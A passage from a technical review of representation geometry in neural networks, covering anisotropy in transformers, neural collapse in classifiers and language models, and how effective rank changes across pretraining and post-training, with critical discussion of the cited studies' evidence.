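The cone also appears in models without a large vocabulary, which should be mostly free of it if rare words are the cause. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested models that build their input from characters or bytes. For each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states from a Wikipedia corpus. Every model had at least one layer where the hidden states were clearly similar to one another. Models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to have even higher averages than those that predict words, and the averages in ByT5's decoder were extremely high.

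The pattern also appears outside text models. In three families of speech models, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. Of the four image transformers, only MiT and ViT had low averages throughout. Most image networks based on convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches with fixed weights, had averages near zero.

Rare words therefore cannot be the only cause. Godey and colleagues attribute anisotropy to attention itself. When they passed random embeddings through an untrained BERT block, the average cosine rose slightly, as expected from averaging. When they first added the same large vector to every input, attention became sharper, with more of each token's weight on a few others. The four-term expansion of the scores behind the collapse theorem may explain this, because one term multiplies the part that all queries share by the differences between the keys. This term grows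 with the shared part and shifts every token's attention toward the same keys. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the shared component grows along with it. This is plausible, but a small added vector had little effect, and their evidence from actual training comes from one BERT run.

They also asked whether the similarity comes from drift, a common shift of all hidden states in one direction. For each model, they correlated each layer's average cosine with the length of its mean vector. Most text models showed a correlation, but GPT-2 and several speech models did not. The paper's two versions disagree about image models. The earlier one, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), reported that drift could explain the similarity in some convolutional networks but not in image transformers, and the 2024 version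 reports roughly the reverse. The correlation is also a poor test of drift. A high average cosine always implies a shared direction, but the length of the raw mean also depends on how long the vectors are, which varies from layer to layer. The correlation can therefore be absent even when the hidden states share a direction.

The strongest challenge to the claim that anisotropy is inherent comes from Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the larger models in Pythia, a family of open language models, spread their embeddings evenly around the origin, and they attribute this to the final LayerNorm. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Godey and colleagues mostly report high similarity in some layers of a model, which an even spread after the last layer does not rule out. But the exceptions Godey and colleagues found,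 MiT and ViT, show that attention does not always lead to high average cosines.

Timkey and van Schijndel's rogue dimensions make all these surveys harder to interpret. A rogue dimension is a single coordinate that can account for most of the average cosine similarity, so differences in raw averages between architectures may largely reflect how strongly each one develops such coordinates.

Word frequency is still part of the explanation. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how far each token's embedding moves around its own average after the initial phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Frequency evidently shapes the embedding table in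 some models, but this measures how individual embeddings move, not how similar different embeddings are. Bernas and colleagues also argue that training amplifies a few dominant directions, and they no longer treat anisotropy as purely a defect, since it may reflect a useful reduction to fewer dimensions.

### Removing anisotropy and adding it

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, left the models unchanged and corrected their hidden states afterwards. They grouped the hidden states into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean, and deleted the few directions in which that cluster varied most. Then they tested how well the similarity of two sentence vectors matches human ratings of similarity in meaning. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings, times 100, on a standard benchmark:

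| Model | Uncorrected | Same directions deleted everywhere | Deleted per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BERT | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

These are large improvements, and most of them come from the simpler correction in the middle column. The deleted directions encoded sentence structure in clusters of full stops, commas and words like "the", and tense in verbs. Before the correction, BERT's vectors for a verb were on average closer to the same verb in the same tense with another meaning (a distance of 14.2) than to the same verb in another tense with the same meaning (14.9). Afterwards, they were closer to the verb with the same meaning (10.3) than to the verb in the same tense (10.5). The correction thus suppresses grammar in favour of meaning, which suits a test of meaning.

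The correction helps less when a trained classifier uses the vectors. Rajaee and Pilehvar trained a small network on BERT's hidden states for six classification tasks, and the correction raised its average score from 61.2 to 63.2. A classifier can learn to discount a dominant direction, while cosine similarity gives it full weight. Much of the harm attributed to anisotropy may therefore affect cosine comparisons of hidden states rather than the model itself.

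Rudman and Eickhoff changed the geometry during fine-tuning, in both directions. Their training loss includes a score of isotropy, the even spread of variance over directions, and the sign of its coefficient determines whether training rewards or penalises an even spread. The score, IsoScore\*, has a complicated definition, but without the smoothing they add for small batches it simplifies to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{d - 1}$$

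It is the participation ratio, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It therefore ignores the mean, which dominates the average cosine.

They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, three fairly small models, on nine tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions about a passage. Rewarding anisotropy scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, lower in five and the same in one. The median gain was only about 0.3 points. On the question-answering task, BERT rose from 87.0 to 87.8. The largest gain was 1.2 points, on an entailment task where repeated runs varied by about as much. The method also had extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances of a lucky result. The trend over the whole range of coefficients is stronger evidence. Pushing towards isotropy tended to lower performance, most clearly on question answering, entailment and sentence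 similarity.

The same experiments also cast doubt on the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues. The penalty moved the mean of the last layer's hidden states towards zero but left their variance concentrated in a few directions. Afterwards the three models had IsoScores of 0.004 to 0.007, which for 768 coordinates corresponds to a participation ratio of about four to six. Hidden states can therefore have a low average cosine and still be extremely anisotropic. Rajaee and Pilehvar found this in GPT-2, where random pairs had cosines near zero after each cluster was centred, but the hidden states lay along a line.

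They measured this with the partition score. For each of several directions $c$, $\exp(c\cdot x)$ is summed over all vectors $x$, and the score is the smallest sum divided by the largest. Before any correction, BERT scored about $5\times10^{-5}$ and GPT-2 about $5\times10^{-174}$. This gap is weak evidence about the models' quality. Because of the exponential, one direction with dot products of around 400 can produce GPT-2's value, and a few very large coordinates can produce dot products of that size.

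Post-processing for isotropy can therefore help with similarity scores, while training for isotropy hurts classifiers. Classifiers need examples of the same class to cluster, and clustered examples fill the space unevenly. None of these experiments measured open-ended generation. In 2023, Godey and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown anisotropy to be a problem for language modelling.

### Comparisons between models

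Surveys of newer models show how much the ranking depends on the statistic. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input embeddings of six open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Input embeddings are the rows of the lookup table, before any layer has processed them.

| Model | Average cosine, uncentred | Length of the mean embedding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.2 |
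| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. That figure compares the lengths of the mean vectors and leaves out SmolLM2. Including SmolLM2 lowers the factor to about ten. The difference mostly reflects the length of the embeddings, and GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings hardly resemble one another in direction. If all embeddings in a table were equally long, the length of their mean would be that length times the square root of the average cosine. By this estimate, GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings have a length of about 100 and Llama's about 1.

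The smallest model, SmolLM2, has an unusually high average cosine similarity, and the three largest models have the lowest. This fits the old view that weak models have crowded embeddings, and Shravan attributes SmolLM2's result to its small size and limited training. But the six models differ in size, data and vocabulary, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these factors. Embeddings that are similar at the input also may not stay similar in later layers.

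Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, controlled for such differences much better. They trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, and varied the amount of text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training). For their main statistic, they applied the RankMe formula to the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final hidden state into a score for each word, and divided the result by its maximum.

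The best models usually had a high rank, but many poor models did too. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the rank varied from 40 to 80 percent of the maximum. Among the smallest models, with a loss near 6.5, it varied from 10 to 80 percent. The worst models were not the most collapsed, and many poor models had a high rank because they combined large batches with little training text. Larger batches consistently raised the rank and lower weight decay reduced it, but neither change consistently affected performance. Loss on familiar text predicted performance on text from other sources better than rank did. The rank of the final hidden states differed little between models and did not explain the differences in performance either.

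Low rank did indicate one weakness that didn't show up in the loss. Some of the smallest models, trained with low weight decay, performed well despite an extremely low rank, but deteriorated badly after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. This pattern was inconsistent in the largest models of the set.

A similar dispute concerns saturation, a decline in the performance of some small models late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot addressed it in *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024). According to the summary of that work in Meyer and Buys's *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), the final-layer representations of small models collapse onto a few dimensions, which then act as a bottleneck. If the final hidden states use only $r$ directions, the table of scores for all words in all contexts has a rank of at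 most $r$, however large the vocabulary is.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether low rank in the unembedding matrix is enough to cause saturation, the decline in performance near the end of training. Pythia-14M saturates just as the rank of this matrix drops sharply. They trained a model of the same size and configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran in sequence instead of in parallel, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained on less text with small batches, reached a much lower rank, but more gradually, and its loss did not deteriorate. Low rank is therefore not sufficient for saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues also call it unnecessary, but showing that would require a model that saturates at high rank, and this comparison doesn't include one.

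High anisotropy or low rank does not by itself identify a bad model. GPT-2 has an average cosine similarity near 0.9 in its last layer and still writes fluent text. Architecture and training settings also change these measures for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing different inputs within one model avoids most of these confounders because the weights stay the same.

### Comparisons between languages in one model

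In August 2026, Meyer and Buys made such a comparison by running translations of the same sentences in 30 languages through nine open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each language and layer, they computed the average cosine similarity of 1,000 random token pairs and the IsoScore of 5,000 tokens. Since the tokens came from many sentences, the results mix similarity within sentences with similarity between them. The developers have not published their training mixtures, so Meyer and Buys estimated how much training text is available in each language from its share of a large web corpus.

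In the final layer, languages with less text had more similar hidden states in all nine models. The rank correlation between corpus size and average cosine was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, between −0.58 and −0.74 in the Qwen models, and between −0.25 and −0.42 in the Gemma models. Measured by IsoScore, variance was also spread more unevenly in languages with less text. The weakest correlations, −0.25 for average cosine and +0.25 for IsoScore in Gemma 3 12B, are too small to distinguish from chance with 30 languages. The direction was less consistent in earlier layers. A quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B, the correlation with average cosine was +0.80, so languages with more text looked more collapsed at that depth.

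Amharic did not fit the pattern. Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script, which gives it no tokens in common with the other 29 languages. The main result also held for the languages in Latin script alone. Tokenization may still contribute, since words in languages with little training text are usually split into more and shorter pieces.

Models generally perform worse in languages with little text, so final-layer similarity does accompany weakness here. To find out whether it contributes to the weakness, Meyer and Buys trained the nine models further on text in ten African languages, with and without the cosine penalty on the final layer. These are the results for the five larger models, with scores averaged over tests of inference, knowledge and mathematics:

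| Model | Change in average cosine, ordinary training | Change with penalty | Score, ordinary training | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | −0.10 | −0.49 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.02 | −0.20 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | −0.20 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | −0.69 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.18 | 36.3 | 36.4 |

The penalty changed the geometry greatly but barely affected the scores. In Qwen3 8B, the average cosine fell by 0.69 and the score rose by 0.1 points. The gains were somewhat larger on mathematics, where Gemma 3 12B rose from 15.6 to 16.5 percent with no worked examples. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the penalty brought no consistent benefit. A penalty on uneven variance also changed the geometry as intended, but improved scores even less.

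High final-layer similarity therefore looks more like a by-product of scarce data than a major cause of poor answers. It can still serve as a warning sign, but training a model directly to reduce it can produce a healthy-looking value while leaving the model almost as weak as before.

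## Neural collapse: when similarity accompanies good classification

Similar final-layer hidden states are associated with scarce training data in multilingual language models, but in classifiers, similar hidden states within a class are associated with thorough training. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs does not have to distinguish one cat from another in its last layer, and prolonged training removes most of the difference between their hidden states.

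Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described this pattern and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 image classifiers across three architectures and seven standard datasets, and analysed the best one for each combination. They continued training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this terminal phase, the training error is practically zero, but the loss can still fall as the networks become more confident in their correct classifications.

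### The four properties

Suppose there are $C$ equally common classes. Let $h$ be an image's last-layer hidden state, $\mu_c$ the mean hidden state of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean of all hidden states. The network scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ and picks the class with the highest score. Four things happen in the terminal phase:

- Variation within classes shrinks. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, which averages $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$ over all images, tends to zero.
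- The class means spread out evenly. The vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them tends to $-1/(C-1)$, which is the widest separation that $C$ vectors can all have from one another.
- The classifier weights align with the class means, so that $w_c$ becomes proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$.
- Decisions reduce to picking the nearest class mean. The class with the highest score is the one with the smallest distance $\|h - \mu_c\|$.

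With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. For example, the means could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which average to the origin. If the classifier uses these means as its weights, with no bias, a new image with the hidden state (0.8, 0.3) gets scores of 0.80, −0.14 and −0.66, so the network assigns it to the first class. The squared distances to the three means are 0.13, 2.01 and 3.05, so the first mean is also the nearest. The class with the highest score must also have the nearest mean here, because the squared distance equals $\|h\|^2 + 1$ minus twice the score, where $h$ is the hidden state.

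Because $C$ collapsed classes use only $C-1$ directions, the effective rank can fall a long way while training succeeds. Suppose that early in training, the images of the three classes scatter evenly in all directions around their class means in a layer with 512 coordinates. If the total variance of this scatter equals the total variance between the means, the effective rank is about 63. As the scatter vanishes, the effective rank falls to 2 and the classes become easier to separate.

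The average cosine between class means is poor evidence for the even arrangement. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that centred vectors of equal length always have an average pairwise cosine of exactly $-1/(C-1)$. For example, the average is −1/3 for the corners of both a square and a regular tetrahedron, but only the tetrahedron's corners are all equally far apart. Evidence for the even arrangement has to include how much the cosines vary from pair to pair, which Papyan and colleagues checked.

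Collapse also varies in degree. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about 0.0001 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet, a much harder dataset of photographs.

### Collapse and accuracy on new images

Papyan and colleagues argued that neural collapse improves performance on new images. After training error reached zero, test accuracy rose by the end of training in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, one network gained 2.9 points and another lost 2.7. Collapse is therefore compatible with good accuracy, but it may not have caused the gains, because the networks also trained for longer. The researchers also chose each learning rate by the test error in the last epoch, which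 favours the later measurement.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) objected that researchers had mostly demonstrated collapse on training images. Hui and colleagues trained three types of network on five image datasets and measured the ratio of within-class to between-class variation. The ratio usually shrank towards zero on training images, but it did not become negligible on test images in any setting. A network can still classify test images correctly when their representations scatter widely around the class mean.

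The two measurements can move in opposite directions. Hui and colleagues trained the same network on between 12,500 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as cats and trucks. With more data, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. The networks that generalised better therefore looked less collapsed on their training data. Hui and colleagues caution that they stopped training at a finite loss. With unlimited training, they would expect the variation among training images to vanish for every amount of data.

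In principle, a network can collapse perfectly on its training data and answer at random on everything else. Collapse isn't necessary for good accuracy either. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that kept a CIFAR-10 classifier's hidden states from clustering by class, and its accuracy on new images did not fall. They also trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where a network memorises the training examples long before it can solve new ones. The hidden states began to cluster during memorisation, so an observer could not tell from tightening clusters whether the network had learned the rule or only the examples.

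### The cost for other tasks

A fully collapsed network discards the differences between inputs that share a label. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with ten types of image that a network learns to sort into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If every new image is mapped to one of two points, a classifier that uses those points can assign only one type to each. It can therefore get at most two of the ten types right, an accuracy of 20 percent.

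Their experiments resembled this example. They trained one network to separate odd from even digits, using 1,000 images, and then fine-tuned it on 500 others to recognise all ten digits. They trained another to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 others to distinguish all eight kinds. In both cases, fine-tuning from a more collapsed checkpoint gave lower accuracy on the finer task. However, the more collapsed checkpoints had also been trained longer on the coarse task, so the experiments do not isolate collapse as the cause.

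Collapse may also help a classifier detect inputs unlike anything in its training data, but it may make the classifier's features transfer less well to new classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both effects in classifiers trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across the layers of one network, VGG17, the strength of collapse correlated at 0.77 with detection performance and −0.60 with transfer performance.

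They then built networks in two parts. They trained the lower part, the encoder, with a penalty that pushes neighbouring hidden states apart. The upper part, the projector, has frozen weights in a simplex arrangement that encourages collapse. The table gives averages over eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error rate of a small classifier that learns the new classes from the hidden states. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones.

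| Network | Part | Within-class variation (lower = more collapsed) | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

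In all three networks, the more collapsed part detected unfamiliar images better and transferred worse. But the two parts also differ in depth and design, so a comparison that changed only the projector is more informative. In VGG17, freezing the projector's weights instead of training them lowered within-class variation from 0.50 to 0.39 and detection error from 74 to 65 percent. However, the two-part version of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, had a lower detection error than the ordinary version (83 against 90 percent) despite being slightly less collapsed (2.75 against 2.47), so something other than collapse must have contributed.

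Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found the opposite effect on detection. A penalty that pulls each hidden state towards its class centre made a CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate but lowered its average detection score from 0.948 to 0.937, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The drop is small, and Ray's detector relies on distances to the class clusters in two layers, whereas Harun and colleagues used the final class scores. Whether collapse helps detection may well depend on the detector.

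Tight clusters do not always hurt transfer. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites evidence that clustering by class on the new task's own data accompanies good transfer. It argues that this clustering matters only along the directions that separate the new classes. Transfer suffers when the model gives similar representations to inputs that the new task requires it to distinguish.

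### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model is also a classifier. Each token in the vocabulary is a class, and its examples are the final hidden states of the contexts that precede it. But *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) explains that language lacks the conditions that produce clean collapse in image classifiers.

The vocabulary is too large for all the classes to be equally far apart. Placing $C$ points at equal distances requires at least $C-1$ dimensions, so a plane can hold three such points but not four. Wu and Papyan's models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions. Token frequencies are also very unequal. In their training text, the average token occurred about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

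Many contexts also have several valid continuations. Over half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", and a comma followed in only about three quarters of them. The hidden state for this context is the same whatever comes next, so it cannot match the class means of both the comma and the other continuations. Finally, developers usually train language models on each text at most a few times, so the models never reach a terminal phase.

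Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In wider and longer-trained models, variation within classes fell, the class means spread more evenly over a sphere, and the model's prediction more often matched the class with the nearest mean. All three changes were associated with lower held-out loss. Other parts of the classical pattern did not develop. The angles between class means became less equal as models grew, and the classifier weights did not align more closely with the class means in wider models.

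Size improves both geometry and loss, so these trends do not show that the two are directly linked. Wu and Papyan therefore compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in held-out loss that each property accounts for.

| Property | $R^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the nearest class mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
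| Even spread of class means over the sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weights with class means | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Variation within classes | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Uniformity of the alignment across tokens | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Some of these links are fairly strong for such similar models. Variation within classes, the property closest to homogenization, has one of the weaker links, and a p-value of 0.049 is unconvincing when it comes from one of seven tests. All 21 copies were also small models trained for a single epoch.

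The trend with size may partly reflect the choice of statistic. Wu and Papyan divide the usual measure of within-class variation by an extra squared distance between class means. If all hidden states double in length, the usual measure stays the same, but theirs falls to a quarter of its value. Class means grew longer in wider and longer-trained models, which would look like collapse on this measure. Abrahao reports that a measure of apparently the same form produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

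Abrahao instead computed shares of the total variance, which do not depend on length, in 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79 to 91 percent of the variance in a late layer came from differences between contexts with the same next token. In GPT-2 XL, whose class means lie almost along a line, the share was 69 percent. Working language models are therefore far from full collapse within classes. The share did not change consistently with model size, so larger models do not seem to be closer to full collapse.

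Abrahao argues that the remaining variation is useful information, which further training should not remove. If the choice between two similar words depends on the context, the hidden states must differ enough to encode that choice. For categories with two possible tokens, Abrahao proves a lower limit on the variation. The limit rises with the amount of information the context provides about which token comes next.

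### Semantic structure before collapse

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, June 2026) studied small artificial languages in which nearly full collapse is possible. In the simplest language, each example consists of an identification number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape. The model has to answer with one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Each of the 800 examples has exactly one correct answer.

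Zhao and colleagues compared the pairwise similarities of examples' last-layer hidden states with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity depends on how many attributes two examples share, while in the collapsed pattern it depends only on whether they have the same label. Early in training, the hidden states matched the semantic pattern, with correlations close to 1 in some models. Red circles were closer to red squares than to blue stars, although the labels did not link the two red shapes. By 10,000 epochs this structure had weakened, and the hidden states had moved towards the collapsed pattern, in which red circles are as far from red squares as from blue stars. Larger models showed both the early structure and its later loss more strongly.

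The same sequence appeared in two more complex languages, including one with a hierarchical grammar. There, traces of the semantic structure survived to the end, especially in narrow models. The early structure was still visible when the researchers left out pairs with the same label, so it was not just a side effect of clustering by label.

These models trained on the same small dataset thousands of times, which language models normally do not do. In Abrahao's measurements of Pythia checkpoints, by contrast, the share of variance between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps and fell to 5 to 7 percent by the middle of training. It then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. Prediction error fell throughout, so even a long decline in category structure did not mean the model was getting worse.

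### Telling useful collapse from damage

In a classifier with $C$ balanced classes, $C-1$ is a reference point for effective rank. A value clearly below it means that the class means are no longer evenly spread, and some classes may have merged. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which rare classes in unbalanced data merged, and the network could no longer tell them apart. Language models have no comparable reference point, because their vocabularies exceed their number of dimensions and much of the variation within classes carries context.

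Tight, well-separated classes on held-out data are good evidence that a classifier has learned its task. Finding out which other distinctions it has lost requires tests on other tasks. This loss matters most for models that developers intend to train further, including language models that go through several post-training stages.

None of these studies reports a link between neural collapse and repetition or output diversity. Image classifiers return a single label, and Wu and Papyan measured performance only by held-out loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that model collapse is a fundamentally different phenomenon from neural collapse, so evidence about model collapse does not establish such a link either.

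## Measurements across training checkpoints and the loss of output diversity

Surveys compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. Following one model through its training removes most of these differences, because the architecture, vocabulary and test texts stay the same across checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). But nearly everything else about the model changes during training, so if effective rank falls while accuracy rises, the two may be unrelated except that both change with the number of training steps.

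Li and colleagues made the broadest measurements of this kind, tracking Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The research institute Ai2 releases the OLMo models openly, along with their checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and took the last-layer hidden state of each text's final token. They then computed the effective rank of these hidden states, which compares texts with one another rather than the tokens within a text.

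### Three phases of pretraining

Training loss fell almost continuously, but effective rank dropped sharply during learning-rate warmup, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later declined again. Li and colleagues found this order in both model families and at all sizes, in intermediate layers as well as the last one, and with different numbers and lengths of texts. In OLMo-2 7B, effective rank rose and fell further late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

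The paper links each phase to a behaviour, but the evidence for the first link is thin. OLMo-2 7B was given seven opening sentences to continue at step 1,000 and again at step 920,000. The early checkpoint looped every time, for example by describing a sky as "dark, dark, dark" until the text ended. The late one wrote mostly coherent prose, though one story kept returning to the same pirate captain. An earlier version of the paper attributes the loops to the collapse of the representations, but the main text of the conference version omits that claim. Neither version counts repetitions or shows text from the checkpoints in between. By step 1,000 the model had seen only about 0.1 percent as much text as the later checkpoint, and a barely trained model tends to loop regardless of its geometry. Effective rank was also higher before the initial drop, when the model had learned even less, so the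 model was not at its worst when its rank was lowest.

For the expansion phase, they measured memorisation in Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. They compared each model's probabilities for the answers with those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding words that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. This stretch was at most four tokens long in 72 percent of cases, so a high correlation between the two sets of probabilities means that the network is reproducing short memorised sequences. The correlation rose while effective rank grew, peaked near the end of the expansion, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

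Accuracy on TriviaQA rose abruptly at about that point, and most of the improvement came while effective rank was falling. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, instead improved during both the expansion and the later contraction of effective rank. Over whole training runs, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, at −0.64 to −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. The reported p-values are tiny, but they mean little because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. The negative sign also depends on which part of training supplied most of the checkpoints, since accuracy and rank rose together during the expansion.

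Even so, an operator who treated falling effective rank as an alarm would have received a warning just as these models were learning to answer factual questions.

### Why effective rank might rise and then fall

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a network small enough to analyse, one that maps each input linearly to a vector and then scores the possible next tokens. Reproducing all three required very unequal token frequencies and fewer dimensions than tokens in the vocabulary, two of the conditions that keep language models from clean neural collapse. Frequent tokens separated first, and their vectors then moved further apart, which raised effective rank. Rare tokens separated last, and because no free dimensions remained, the network encoded them mostly along directions it already used heavily. The final contraction disappeared when the researchers made all tokens equally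 common, gave the network enough dimensions, or replaced the usual loss with squared error.

Their proof concerns the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of representations. Under a balanced starting condition, they change at a rate

$$|\dot\sigma_i| = \eta\,|g_i|\,\sigma_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how far the model's current errors line up with direction $i$. Strong directions therefore tend to grow faster. However, growth in proportion to size does not lower effective rank by itself. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by half, they become 3 and 1.5, and their shares of the variance stay at 80 and 20 percent. The contraction must come from differences in $g_i$, that is, from the errors on rare tokens lining up more with the strong directions. The simulation displays this, but the theorem does not establish it. The analysis also assumes that learning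 from one text leaves the representations of all others unchanged, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

If the account holds for real models, the late fall in effective rank reflects a shortage of dimensions for rare words and would be a normal result of learning rather than a sign of damage.

### What the weak directions contribute

To test whether a low effective rank means that a model can do without its weaker directions, Li and colleagues deleted directions from the hidden states of finished models and measured accuracy on SciQ again. The table shows three of their six models.

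| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. The models did no better than guessing when only the ten strongest directions were kept, and only slightly better with fifty. Deleting the ten strongest directions barely changed their scores.

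Most of the variance therefore has little to do with whether the model can answer a question. Deleting the strongest directions would usually raise effective rank, since the remaining variance is spread more evenly, but accuracy stayed almost the same. Li and colleagues conclude that a good statistic should use the whole spectrum, and they consider effective rank such a statistic. It is better than the variance share of the top few directions, but RankMe, which uses singular values, would respond more strongly if training damaged the weak directions. The experiment also doesn't show that a naturally low effective rank is harmful, because a model can compress its weak directions without erasing them.

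### Effective rank during post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct.

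Li and colleagues measured effective rank through all three stages of training Tülu 3.1 8B, an Ai2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of web texts as before. It rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. They point out that DPO's loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell a matching example from a non-matching one, and that such losses are known to raise rank in image models.

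To see what the fall under RLVR meant for behaviour, they tested the model on AMC-23, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They drew $N = 512$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged the following estimate over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

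After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than its DPO starting point at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on some problems and loses its rare successes on others. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 1 percent. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@16 is 0.48 and its pass@256 is 0.96. If training raises the first rate to 50 percent and lowers the second to zero, both averages become 0.50, which is a slight rise for pass@16 and a large drop for pass@256.

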